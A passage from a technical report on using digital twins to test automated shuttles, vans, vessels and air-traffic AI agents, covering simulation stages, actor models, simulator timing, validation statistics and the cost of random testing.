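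| Stage | What is real | Emergent behaviour it can show | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural model | Only the planned rules | Traffic waves, deadlock, queues for a remote operator | Effects of timers and other details of the code |
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Planners that keep adjusting to each other, retries that coincide | Slow calculation, if the simulator waits for the software |
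| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software, its computer and some controllers | Interactions that depend on late decisions or lost messages | The vehicle's actual grip, braking and sensor noise |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole vehicle, on a closed track | Interactions that depend on its actual motion and radio delays | How the public will react to it |

The earlier stages remain useful after a team moves on to later ones. Hardware-in-the-loop testing has to run in real time, so a team can try far fewer situations with it than with a behavioural model. It would be wasteful to discover only on a test track that two shuttles wait for each other for ever, when a behavioural model could have shown it.

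Engineers can also use the twin to make decisions about hardware before fitting it. The AITHENA partners at RWTH Aachen University used a digital model of their research vehicle to decide where to put its roof sensors and which way to point them. A similar exercise for the shuttle might show that a sensor position that works well on an empty road leaves a blind spot when another shuttle pulls up alongside.

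### What early discovery saves

Changing a rule in a model should cost less than changing a finished vehicle, but there is little evidence about how much less. Soltani reports "significant efficiency gains" from testing Ford's automatic emergency braking with the project's simulators, but leaves it to future work to confirm that the approach reduces the time and cost of bringing products to market. Gkentsidis and colleagues say that early in-the-loop testing helps to find unexpected behaviour before the full vehicle is available, but they describe their set-up as a proof of concept that needs a more faithful and responsive twin.

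Staunton (2020), in *Semi-controlled testing at the Culham Science Centre*, describes a 2017 NASA competition in which entrants programmed a simulated humanoid robot. The winner then transferred the solution to one of only four real robots of that type, reportedly in three hours. This suggests that simulation can save a great deal of time on scarce hardware, but it does not show how much is saved by finding a particular fault at a particular stage. Staunton also points out that the robot would have failed at anything beyond its well-defined tasks.

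The shuttle's developers could collect better figures themselves by recording the stage at which they found each problem, the earliest stage at which they could have found it, and the hours they spent fixing it.

### Choosing how the other road users behave

Developers have five main ways to control the other actors, which differ mainly in whether the actors react to the shuttle.

| Method | Does the actor react to the shuttle? | Good use | Main weakness |
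|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tracks | No | Reproducing a real event | Becomes unrealistic once the shuttle departs from the recording |
| Scripts | Only at triggers the tester sets | Repeating a precise test | Limited to reactions the tester foresaw |
| Rule-based models | Yes | Large amounts of traffic | People may not follow the rules in the model |
| Learned models | Yes, if trained to | Varied, humanlike behaviour | Unreliable in situations unlike the training data |
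| Copies of the system | Yes | Encounters within a fleet | Represent only vehicles with the same software |

Recorded tracks are appealing because real people produced them, but the recorded vehicles cannot react to the vehicle under test. In one AITHENA exercise, Siemens engineers imported the measured paths of two test vehicles into a simulator to reproduce an encounter. Replaying them works well as long as the vehicle under test repeats its original path. If the shuttle brakes where the original vehicle did not, the recorded car behind will drive into it. Replay therefore suppresses genuine emergent behaviour and can create false collisions.

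Scripts may contain triggers, so a pedestrian might step out when the shuttle is 20 metres away and then cross at a steady pace whatever the shuttle does. That is enough to test an emergency stop, but it cannot reproduce the common situation in which the pedestrian and the shuttle both wait, both start and both stop again.

Rule-based actors keep reacting, so the shuttle and the traffic can affect each other repeatedly. Developers can fit the rules to measurements. *Corridor for new mobility Aachen-Düsseldorf* (2021) describes a German project in which researchers recorded road users' movements and used them to improve how simulated drivers move sideways and change lanes. The rules are still a simplification, and a model of sensible drivers will not show what happens when an impatient driver squeezes past the shuttle.

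A learned model takes its behaviour from data rather than hand-written rules, so it may capture habits that an engineer would never think to specify. But training data recorded before the shuttle arrived contains no examples of how people behave around it. Pedestrians who discover that the shuttle always stops for them may start walking in front of it, which could block a whole street.

Copies of the shuttle are essential for testing a fleet, as the collision that Cavaleri and colleagues describe shows. They also take little effort to write, because the developers already have the software. A copy will share the original's mistakes, though, which is realistic for a fleet but misleading if the copy stands in for another company's vehicle. Other companies may not want to share their code, but they could provide a sealed twin that exchanges only positions and messages. This would resemble a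 "system of twinned systems", the term that *Systems of Twinned Systems* (Adesanya, Castro Silva and colleagues, 2025) uses for independent systems that work together, each with its own twin. One of the paper's examples is a line of automated vehicles with no central controller, whose twins jointly set the speed and the gaps between vehicles.

Human participants can fill some of the remaining gaps. The UK project in Soltani's report connected a pedestrian simulator at the University of Leeds to a driving simulator at Millbrook, so that a person on foot could safely encounter a vehicle under test. *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a more flexible setup that combines real and virtual vehicles with several human drivers. People react in ways no modeller anticipated, but they get tired, know that nobody will be hurt, and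 cannot take part in a million runs.

A sensible combination for the shuttle would be rule-based traffic for most runs, copies of the shuttle for the rest of the fleet, and learned models or volunteers for the most important encounters. Recorded tracks are useful for checking that the twin can reproduce a known event.

### Learned world simulators

Some developers now use neural networks to generate the whole scene as well as the actors. A learned world simulator takes the vehicle's latest action and produces the sensor data that might follow. Wayve's GAIA-2, from 2025, generates video for several cameras at once. Waymo's World Model, introduced in February 2026, generates lidar data as well as camera images.

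The main addition is variety. An engineer can ask for snow on a familiar street or an animal in the road without building either by hand. This could expose the vehicle's software to many more unusual scenes, which it has to handle from raw sensor data.

To reproduce emergent behaviour, these simulators must meet further requirements. When two shuttles meet, each needs its own view of the same generated world, including the other's latest action. The generated pedestrians and drivers must also react plausibly as road users repeatedly adjust to one another. A network can make a cyclist give way too readily even if it renders the cyclist perfectly. Because the network combines the place, actors, weather and sensors in one model, engineers cannot easily replace one layer to find out why two generated shuttles deadlock, as they could in a conventional twin.

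Developers can get some of the benefit without this difficulty by using a conventional simulator to control the movements and a learned one to generate the images. This approach still requires good behavioural models for the actors.

### Joining simulators and keeping time

Few teams write every layer in one program. Moylan cites a 2015 approach that pairs one simulator for the system of interest with another for its surroundings. Larger set-ups may add separate simulators for pedestrians, radio links or the control room.

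The simulators need a common format for the data they exchange. Long and Hodicky (2025), in *Digital Twins*, describe a defence system that uses the High-Level Architecture, a standard for connecting simulators. Each component must provide its data in an agreed form but need not expose its internal workings. The team connected a twin of a small drone this way and replaced it with improved versions as the drone's flight model was trained on more flight data. The shuttle's developers could do the same when they replace a behavioural model with real software.

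Simulators that share a data format can still run on different clocks. *Cybersecurity in Motion* (2023) points out that the parts of a digital twin may advance in different time steps and are hard to synchronise. Suppose the traffic simulator sends positions ten times a second and the shuttle's simulator runs a hundred times a second. A car travelling at 30 mph will appear to stand still for nine steps and then jump forward by 1.3 metres. The shuttle's software might treat the pause as sudden braking and brake too. The simulated driver behind then reacts to the shuttle, and a disturbance spreads through traffic that was flowing normally.

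Delay can be just as misleading as jerky movement. The earlier line of shuttles, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a delay of 0.5 seconds, absorbs small disturbances. If each shuttle runs in its own simulator and the links between simulators add 0.2 seconds, the total delay rises to 0.7 seconds and the simulated line produces traffic waves. These look exactly like the waves caused by smoothing the sensor readings, but they would not occur on the street. The developers might redesign a good controller to get rid of this simulation artefact.

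Conversely, if the simulators exchange data instantly while the real shuttles would have to wait for a radio message, the twin may fail to show waves that would occur in service.

When everything is software, engineers can make every simulator finish a time step before any starts the next. They then add the delays the real system would have. This method is slower but repeatable. It does not work in tests with human participants or real hardware, because neither can pause while another simulator catches up. Those tests need fast connections and accurate time stamps, and the simulators may have to estimate where an actor has moved since the last message.

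Distance makes the problem worse. The UK project connected its sites over the public internet, which Soltani considers suitable for about 10 to 20 updates a second. For more than 50, he suggests a dedicated network may be preferable. He warns that some systems, such as those controlling a vehicle's motion, must respond within a few milliseconds. A team can reduce the problem by running closely linked parts, such as the braking model and its controller, at the same site and sending only data that updates less often between sites.

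### OmniCAV

The OmniCAV project tried to combine most of these elements for a real place. It aimed to build a testing tool that manufacturers, insurers and accreditation bodies could use to assess automated vehicles. A UK government grant covered £2.7 million of the £3.9 million total cost. The consortium began with 11 members, and its first leader was Latent Logic, a start-up that used AI to simulate realistic road users.

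Moylan describes four stages. The first was to collect data for a twin of the 32-kilometre loop in Oxfordshire, which included urban, suburban and rural roads. Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, built a three-dimensional model from lidar scans and other sources, and Oxfordshire County Council supplied data for the traffic lights. The team also modelled satellite positioning errors and weak reception, which matter on country roads. Rural roads were important to the plan because, according to Moylan, no simulation at the time covered both rural and urban roads.

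In the second stage, the partners produced a library of scenarios from accident records, insurance claims and hazard analysis. In the third stage, they joined the simulators. A traffic simulator from the software company Aimsun controlled the general flow of vehicles, and XPI's driving simulator handled road users close to the vehicle under test. This division saves computing power, since a car half a kilometre away does not need to be simulated in detail. However, if a road user's behaviour changes when it passes from one simulator to the other, the vehicle under test may react to an artefact of the simulation.

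The vehicle was an electric van made by Arrival, with Arrival's automated driving system. The team replaced the van's sensors and actuators with models so that they could test its detection and decisions without altering the system inside its design boundary. Where they could, they fed simulated sensor data into the van's computer through the same types of connection as in the real van. Sensor makers had no common interface, so the team had to build around particular products and would have to make changes for each new sensor.

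The fourth stage was to compare the simulation with physical tests, then move the van from the simulator to a controlled site and finally to public roads. The van had to be shown to be safe at each step before it moved to the next. The controlled site was Culham Science Centre, which has about 10 kilometres of private roads and had hosted trials of self-driving vehicles for more than four years. Staunton, who worked there, warned that even a good simulator would miss some events, such as a flooded road or a large sinkhole that looked like a puddle. He recommended matching each simulation to a real location and adding such events as they occurred.

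The project ended in November 2021. Aimsun's *VeriCAV*, a web page named after another project but describing OmniCAV's partners and route, briefly describes the outcome. The University of Warwick's WMG ran scenarios in the simulator, and the partners repeated them on the test track or the Oxfordshire loop and used the results to improve the model. They also ran thousands of simulations to identify unusual cases that needed real-world testing. Agreeing on a common reference system for the three-dimensional twin, the alignment problem described earlier, took some work.

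Aimsun says this approach let the partners concentrate on about a thousand miles of road testing under specific conditions instead of a billion or more. It does not explain how they arrived at that figure. A thousand miles might be enough to check particular predictions from the twin, but it could not demonstrate a low fatality rate in the way the RAND calculation requires.

More importantly for Moylan's thesis, Aimsun does not describe any of the unusual cases, and neither Aimsun nor Moylan's earlier paper identifies any emergent behaviour found with the twin. OmniCAV is therefore a detailed example of how to build a test environment, but its published accounts do not show that the tests found a dangerous interaction before a real vehicle encountered it.

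### Plymouth Sound

The case for testing before construction is stronger for ships. Harrison (2022) explains in *Model-based engineering and the digital thread* that navies tend to buy ships in small batches and want the first of each class in service quickly. The first vessel may therefore have to serve as both prototype and working ship.

Plymouth Sound, on the south-west coast of England, is demanding for an uncrewed vessel because several waterways meet there and naval ships, commercial vessels and pleasure boats share the water. Thales UK planned to use its twin of the Sound before deployment and during operation, when the twin would check a vessel's decisions as the vessel made them. This would go further than OmniCAV, which concentrated on testing before deployment.

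Janes reported that Thales and its partner M Subs, a submersible manufacturer, already had sensors around the Sound. The Engineer's *Plymouth Sound to become proving ground for autonomous marine vessels* reports that the sensors then reached a few kilometres out to sea, and that the team hoped to cover several hundred kilometres within five years. The team also planned for real autonomous vessels to communicate with one another on the range to work out courses that avoided collisions. This experiment could have shown whether vessels that adjust to one another settle on safe courses or keep changing course.

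It is unclear what became of the Thales twin. By 2024 the company was developing another one to evaluate new systems on land platforms, and expected to finish live trials in early 2025 (Kemp, 2024, *Thales digital twin system set for trials in UK next year*). Kemp does not link this twin to the work at Plymouth.

In February 2026, the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) announced the first stage of a new sensor and weather test range on the Breakwater Fort in the Sound. Its partners include the Ministry of Defence, the Met Office and the University of Plymouth. They intend to measure how well sensors work in coastal conditions, use the measurements to improve simulation models, and build a real-time twin of the Sound. Richard Dudley, NPL's principal scientist on the project, called a real-time twin of Plymouth's maritime traffic "a huge metrology challenge". Later phases will add sensors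 across a wider area and underwater. NPL does not mention Thales or the earlier twin.

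## Checking the twin against reality

The most direct way to check a twin is to drive the finished machine and see whether it behaves as the twin predicted. The shuttle's developers can't do this yet, but they can check much of what surrounds the shuttle, because the street already exists and people already walk and drive there. They can also bench-test sensors and brakes from suppliers long before anyone assembles a vehicle.

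How accurate the twin must be depends on its purpose. Wright, Khatry and colleagues (2026), in *Twins, pyramids and environments*, want a virtual test environment to be accurate enough for the algorithm under test to respond as it would in the real world. By that standard, the shuttle's twin must reproduce the way rain scatters lidar pulses, but probably not the colour of a shop front. Practitioners who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, pointed out that a simulator may be adequate for testing planning but not perception or hardware timing. Developers should therefore say what their twin is valid for, such as predicting queues in the control room, so that someone can check the claim.

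The developers can start by checking each sensor and road-user model on its own. They then replay real drives, compare how road users react to one another, and check whether the twin reproduces an emergent effect known from reality. Whenever a real part of the shuttle becomes available, they repeat the checks that involve it.

### Checking each model alone

To check a lidar model, engineers place a real lidar in front of a target, record what it measures, and simulate the same arrangement. They compare the distances, the noise and the number of missed points, then repeat the test in rain, in low sun and with dirt on the lens. The simulated surroundings need checking too. Wright and colleagues note that if a vehicle has radar, modellers may have to give each significant object a radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the object reflects radar.

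The UK project Sim4CAMSens did this kind of work on cameras, radar and lidar from 2023 to June 2025. According to TechWorks' *Sim4CAMSens project final report* (2026), the partners tested the sensors in laboratories, in the field and on proving grounds to find out what degrades each one's performance, and collected data to validate their models. They also produced a method for working out the minimum accuracy a simulation needs. One partner, Oxford RF, worked with the simulation company Claytex to model its first production radar while the radar was still in development, and they verified that the simulated data worked with Oxford RF's signal-processing code. The shuttle's developers could work with their suppliers in the same way.

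Moylan adds that a sensor model should match the real sensor's uncertainties as well as its typical behaviour. If the real lidar occasionally loses a dark-coated pedestrian for half a second, a model that never does so will overstate the shuttle's performance, even if the model's average error is correct.

Wright and colleagues suggest that developers of autonomous vehicles borrow the "testing pyramid" from aerospace. Aircraft makers run many tests on materials, fewer on components and assemblies, and very few on the complete aircraft. They use the results at each level to inform the next. This approach suits the shuttle because developers can run the lower-level tests without one. But emergent behaviour tends to appear near the top of the pyramid, where tests are fewest.

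### Replaying real drives

OmniCAV tested its automated van in simulation before driving it on the road. To test the simulator, Moylan explains, the team planned to drive the van first, record the drive, replay the same situation in simulation and compare the results.

Before they have a shuttle, the developers can fit its planned sensors to an ordinary van and drive the route. They then make a simulated van follow the recorded path exactly and compare its sensor data with the recording. They can also run the shuttle's perception software on both sets of data. If the software detects a cyclist at 30 metres in the recording but at 45 metres in the simulation, the twin makes detection too easy. Once they have a prototype, they can let its driving software control the simulated vehicle and compare the simulated braking and steering with the prototype's on the street.

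The recordings need a common clock. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (Liu, 2026) points out that vehicle signals, traffic-light states and roadside observations usually arrive at different frequencies, and proposes aligning them by their timestamps before each replay. If a camera's timestamps are 0.2 seconds late, a cyclist travelling at 15 mph will be 1.3 metres out of place, and the developers might spend weeks correcting a sensor model that was already accurate.

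One simulated drive that matches a real one is weak evidence that the twin is accurate, because real drives vary. Suppose a prototype makes the same stop ten times and finishes between 1.8 and 2.4 metres from the line, while the twin finishes at 2.1 metres every time. The twin gets the average right but misses the variation, and an unusually late stop may be what causes trouble with the vehicle behind. Some simulators also give different results when they repeat the same scenario, so the developers should repeat both the real drive and the simulated one.

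They also need to keep some drives back. If they adjust the twin until it matches a drive, that drive can't serve as an independent test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, consistently separates real-world data used to build a simulation from real-world data used to evaluate it.

Replay is less useful for checking interactions, because recorded road users can't react to the shuttle. For those, the developers have to compare patterns of behaviour instead of individual drives.

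### Comparing how road users react

Two useful patterns are how long a gap in the traffic drivers need before they pull out, and how soon and how hard they brake when the vehicle in front slows down. A camera at a junction can record both, and the developers then measure the same things in the twin.

Comparing averages is not enough. Suppose real drivers accept gaps spread evenly between 3 and 7 seconds, while every simulated driver accepts a gap of exactly 5 seconds. The averages are identical, but no simulated driver pulls out into a 3-second gap, which is when the shuttle would have to brake hard.

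Two common statistics reveal the difference. Both use the cumulative distribution, *F*(*x*), which is the fraction of values at or below *x*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical difference between the real and simulated curves, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance is the total area between the curves:

*W* = ∫ |*F*<sub>real</sub>(*x*) − *F*<sub>twin</sub>(*x*)| d*x*

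The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which the values in one distribution would have to shift to match the other, in the units of the measurement. In this example, the KS distance is 0.5 and the Wasserstein distance is 1 second.

Even if the twin's distributions match the real ones, the twin can be wrong about how one action depends on another. It might contain the right number of hard stops but place them at random, whereas real drivers brake hard mostly when someone cuts in. The developers should therefore compare simulated and real responses to similar events, such as how drivers brake when a van pulls out less than 10 metres ahead.

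Because these measurements predate the shuttle, the developers should repeat them when the first prototype runs on the street.

### A positive control

A twin needs to be checked against an emergent effect known to be real. If it can't reproduce that effect, its failure to show any emergent behaviour in the shuttle is not reassuring. Laboratories use positive controls for the same reason. When they test samples for a virus, they also test one known to contain it, and if that sample comes back negative, the other negative results mean little.

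A traffic jam that forms without an external cause is a good control for checking a digital twin. In a 2008 experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan, 22 people drove round a circular track 230 metres long, trying to keep a steady speed of about 30 km/h. There was no junction, obstruction or breakdown, but small differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop. The jam then moved backwards round the circle at roughly 20 km/h.

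The shuttle's developers can put 22 of their simulated human drivers on the same track, with front bumpers about 10.5 metres apart, without programming anyone to brake. They then check whether a jam forms, how long it takes and how fast it moves. They should also run a negative control with only a few cars on the track, where traffic ought to flow freely. If jams form there too, they are probably an artefact of the twin.

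A twin can pass this test for the wrong reason. If developers keep adjusting the drivers until a jam appears, the jam shows only that the adjustment worked. They should calibrate the driver model with data from the street, then run the circular track without changing the model. A delay between connected simulators can also produce a jam, as in the earlier shuttle example. Developers can check for this by rerunning the control with shorter time steps and faster links. If the jam disappears, the simulator probably caused it.

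Passing the test supports only the twin's model of how human drivers follow one another. It does not show that two simulated shuttles will negotiate a narrow street realistically, or that a simulated phone mast failure will affect the right vehicles. Those mechanisms need their own controls. For the shuttles, the developers could run two small robots in a laboratory corridor, with rules that deliberately make them give way too readily, and check whether the twin predicts how often they deadlock. For shared services, they could cut the phone link to several parked vans at once and check whether the vans reconnect as the twin predicts.

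### Why accurate parts can make an inaccurate whole

A part can pass its own test with a small error that becomes important when many copies interact. In the traffic model described earlier, a line of vehicles absorbs small disturbances if each vehicle's sensitivity multiplied by its delay is less than one half. Suppose the shuttle has a sensitivity of 0.8 per second and a real delay of 0.65 seconds, but the twin uses a delay of 0.60 seconds. With an error of only 0.05 seconds, the twin would look excellent in a test of a single vehicle. But the product is 0.52 for the real shuttles and 0.48 for the simulated ones, so a long line of real shuttles would amplify slow disturbances that would die out in the twin.

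Connections between accurate parts can also be wrong or missing. Moylan warns that interactions within the simulator can produce false results and calls for open architectures that avoid this.

*Causal testing* is one way to check the connections. In *Reliable Counterparts*, Somers, Clark and colleagues (2022) applied it to a digital twin of a UR10, an industrial robot arm with six joints. Experts first draw a diagram in which each arrow means that changing one variable should change another. The testers then use data from the twin to estimate the size of each effect. They don't need to run every case, because the diagram and existing data let them infer what would have happened if one variable had been different.

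Somers and colleagues ran the model 105 times with random starting positions and targets, and simplified the problem to two neighbouring joints. As they expected, a joint's final angle affected its angle halfway through the movement. Changing the final angle from 0 to 2.8 radians changed the halfway angle by an estimated −1.45 radians (95% confidence interval −1.92 to −0.98). They also expected the starting angle of joint 1 to affect the path of joint 2, because the arm's motion should account for all its joints to be safe near people. For the same size of change, the estimated effect was only −0.14 radians, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.34. Since this interval includes zero, they found no evidence of the connection, and they treated this as a fault in the twin.

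This result is useful given the few runs, but it is not conclusive. The interval is wide enough to include a real effect of half a radian, which more runs might have revealed. The twin was also not connected to a physical arm during the study, so the test compared it with what experts expected rather than with how a real arm moves.

The method suits the shuttle because it tests relationships directly. The developers could draw an arrow from the shuttle's braking to the van driver's decision to overtake, and another from that decision to the cyclist's swerve. If the twin shows no effect along one of these arrows, it can't reproduce the chain of events, however realistic its vans and cyclists are. But the diagram must not contain loops. If two shuttles keep reacting to each other, the developers would have to treat each shuttle's action at each moment as a separate variable, so that the first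 shuttle's action at one moment affects the second shuttle's action at the next.

### False alarms and missed hazards

A twin can raise a false alarm by showing a dangerous behaviour that would not happen in reality, or miss a hazard by failing to show one that would. A false alarm wastes engineers' time and may lead them to spoil a good design, but they can detect it by trying to reproduce the behaviour with real equipment. A missed hazard is harder to discover because the results give them no reason to look for it.

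Agreement on ordinary driving is weak evidence that a twin will catch hazards. Suppose the shuttles have 10,000 encounters with cyclists, 10 of which become dangerous. A twin that predicts a safe outcome every time will be right in 9,990 cases, or 99.9%, but will miss every hazard. Ordinary driving also tends to leave wide margins, so an error in the braking model may make no difference until a shuttle has to stop suddenly.

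Testing simulated failures on a track helps measure false alarms. To find missed hazards, the team must also test situations that the twin predicted would be safe. Random selection would require a great many tests. If a hazard occurs in one situation in a thousand, 300 random tests have a 74% chance of missing it (0.999<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.74). It makes more sense to choose situations in which the twin predicted a narrow escape, or in which a small change to its assumptions changed the predicted outcome.

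### How well simulations have predicted failures

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to connect simulation and track testing in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They wrote formal specifications of scenarios and safety conditions, used simulation to generate test cases, and selected some to run with a real autonomous vehicle at an industrial test facility. They concluded that simulation can effectively identify which cases to run on a track, and that researchers can systematically evaluate the gap between simulation and reality. This supports the general approach, though the vehicles and simulators they used are now old.

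Another approach is to use more than one simulator. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested what they call "digital siblings", two general-purpose simulators that together stand in for a twin the testers can't obtain. They used BeamNG, in which vehicles can deform, and Udacity, in which they are rigid. They tested three neural networks on keeping a car in its lane. Each network had one version that used ordinary simulated images and another that used images altered to look like camera footage.

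A search program generated 10,260 winding roads as tests. The team ran every road in both simulators and grouped the roads by their number of turns and their sharpest curve. For each group, it multiplied the failure rates from the two simulators to get a combined prediction. It then ran the same roads in a digital twin of a one-sixteenth-scale electric car and compared the failure rates. The table gives the correlation with the twin in each case, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

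| Network | Images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | Simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2 | Altered | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur | Altered | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch | Altered | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The combination did best in four of the six cases, sometimes by very little. Even its highest correlation, 0.710, accounts for only about half of the variation in the twin's failure rates (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Predictions were worse for the networks that used altered images. Those networks completed 95% of trial roads on average, against 69% for the others, so they failed less often, which may have made their failures harder to predict. If so, the method would become less reliable as the system improves.

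Multiplying the failure rates reduces false alarms at the risk of missing hazards. If a group of roads has a failure rate of 0.9 in one simulator and 0.1 in the other, the combined rate is only 0.09. Biagiola and colleagues chose this rule because teams have a limited budget for physical tests and want to spend it on failures that are likely to be real. A team searching for missed hazards could instead calculate the probability that at least one simulator shows a failure, which is 1 − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.91 if the two are independent. This would give it many more cases to investigate. Cases where the simulators disagree are also worth examining, because at least one simulator must be wrong.

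That study compared its results with a twin, not with the physical car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a real car, again a small one, with a camera and a depth sensor. They drove it around obstacles on two indoor tracks and repeated the same scenarios under three other conditions. In the first, everything was simulated. In the second, the real car moved around the track, but its driving software received simulated sensor data. In the third, known as mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added.

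Across hundreds of tests, full simulation underestimated how much the real car's behaviour varied. Using the real car with simulated sensor data made the movement more realistic but did not correct the perception errors. Mixed reality came closest to the real runs and was the only one of the three methods that reproduced the real system's failures. Differences in perception affected the car's behaviour more than differences in movement did. This suggests that testing a real shuttle with simulated cameras could still miss important failures.

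Neither experiment provides much evidence about emergent behaviour between vehicles. The digital siblings drove alone, and the obstacles on the indoor tracks did not move. The indoor-track team also ran the driving software on the same workstation under all four conditions to make the comparison fair, but this removed the differences in computing delay that might matter when two vehicles react to each other.

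Such narrow comparisons are common. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in automated driving. Of these, 94% reported some procedure for measuring or validating the gap, but only 61 (26%) used measures from more than one of four categories: sensors and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Even those 61 did not necessarily establish which discrepancies changed the result of a safety test. A more realistic camera image alone is therefore not evidence that a twin will predict more of the real failures.

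### Assembling the evidence: a twin of UK airspace

Developers need a way to show how the many partial checks support an overall claim. Project Bluebird provides a detailed example. The air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter have built a digital twin of the airspace over England that the London Area Control Centre manages. They use the twin to train and test AI agents that give instructions to aircraft.

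*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out an assurance case for this twin. It is structured like a safety case, but its top-level claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". The argument has four parts, covering the data entering the twin, the virtual airspace, the prediction of aircraft movements, and the AI agents.

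For the first three parts, the team compares the incoming data with the real world, a replay of past flights with the incoming data, and predicted flights with the replay. This helps to locate errors. If a replayed flight already differs from the radar data, for instance, the prediction model did not cause that error. The replay has known simplifications. It records positions every six seconds, cannot yet represent holding patterns, and treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed.

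One line of argument runs from the top claim down to measurements:

1. The twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses.
2. One reason is that it predicts aircraft movements well enough.
3. In particular, it represents the uncertainty in those movements well enough.
4. For descending Boeing 737-800s, its simulated flights have the same spread of speeds, descent rates and descent times as real ones.
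5. The evidence is the KS and Wasserstein distances between simulated descents and real descents that the team kept out of the training data.

Uncertainty matters here because controllers usually don't know an aircraft's weight or how quickly its pilot will respond. The standard industry model predicts one descent, whereas the twin generates many. Keane and colleagues report KS distances between 0.145 and 0.159. The Wasserstein distances are 2.7 to 4.5 knots for airspeed, 180 to 187 feet per minute for the rate of descent, and 31.8 seconds for the time to reach the bottom of the descent.

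Keane and colleagues set no threshold for failure, so it is hard to say whether these results are good enough. They begin by asking whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of the model improve on old ones. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers about 3.5 nautical miles in 31.8 seconds, and controllers in this airspace must typically keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The 31.8 seconds is a difference between two distributions, not the error for any one flight, but it shows why somebody has to decide how much difference is acceptable. They do not yet claim that the twin is assured, and say the framework sets out the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds it must meet.

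The descent evidence also covers aircraft one at a time. Two aircraft following each other through the same wind may both be faster than usual, and a twin could match the overall distribution without reproducing the link between them. A further check might compare the spacing between successive aircraft in the twin with the spacing in the radar records. More broadly, Keane and colleagues assume that they can assure the twin separately from each AI agent, but acknowledge that the two together might produce emergent behaviour that separate assurance would not anticipate.

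### What regulators ask of virtual tests

Manufacturers will usually build the models they use to argue for their own products. Wright and colleagues expect that regulators won't have the staff or software to investigate every model, and will instead require manufacturers to provide evidence about the model's validation, uncertainty, data quality and integrity.

EU rules for fully automated vehicles already take this approach. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 allows manufacturers to use virtual tests as evidence for approval if they show that their simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers five properties, which also appear in the UN's guidelines for validating automated driving:

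- **Capability:** what the tools can simulate, and the risks of relying on them.
- **Accuracy:** how closely their results match measured data.
- **Correctness:** whether the data and algorithms are sound.
- **Usability:** whether the users have the necessary training and manage the tools properly.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether the tools suit the particular system and its ODD.

UN members have since worked on binding rules for automated driving systems, so developers should check which texts are in force before planning a test programme around these five properties.

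The shuttle's developers could offer their circular-track test as evidence of capability and their comparisons of gaps and braking as evidence of accuracy. They would also need to record which version of the twin passed each check. If the twin keeps learning from live data, its validation results always describe an earlier version. Keane and colleagues note that European and US aviation authorities consider such real-time learning incompatible with current certification processes. A simple solution is to freeze the twin for each series of tests and repeat the positive controls after every update.

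## Choosing which scenarios to run

Even with a well-checked twin, the shuttle's developers can run only a tiny fraction of the situations the shuttle might meet. Drawing situations at random, in the proportions in which they occur on the street, takes too long to produce rare dangerous events, on the road and often in simulation as well.

### What random testing costs

Moylan's figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles with the same fatality rate would have to drive before anyone could estimate that rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence.

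If testers count *x* deaths, chance variation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.96√*x* on either side of the count. As a fraction of the count, this is 1.96/√*x*. Setting the fraction to 0.2 gives the number of deaths:

*x* = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 96 deaths correspond to about 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 400 years to drive that far.

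It takes less driving to show only that the rate is no worse than the human one, provided nobody dies during the test. To show with confidence *C* that the probability of failure per trial is below *p*, testers need this many trials without a failure:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

If each mile counts as a trial, this comes to 275 million miles, or 12.5 years of driving for the same fleet. Even a thousand simulators running at ten times real time would take four years to cover 8.8 billion miles at 25 mph.

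The same formula applies to emergent behaviour. Suppose two shuttles block each other only when it is raining hard (5% of runs), the square is crowded (10%) and a van is in the loading bay (10%). If these conditions are independent, they coincide in 1 of 2,000 random runs. For a 95% chance of seeing the blockage at least once, the developers need about 6,000 runs. At 80 seconds per run, that takes five and a half days on one computer, which is feasible. A behaviour that appears in one run in a million would take more than seven years to find with the same probability.

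The developers also learn little about a behaviour's frequency from seeing it once. To estimate the blockage's frequency to within 20%, they would need to see it 96 times, which would take about 192,000 runs.

Moylan's plan to avoid most of this mileage by choosing critical scenarios is reasonable for finding dangerous behaviour. But these scenarios cannot replace the 8.8 billion miles for measuring the fatality rate unless the testers also know how often each scenario occurs in service.

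### Making rare conditions common

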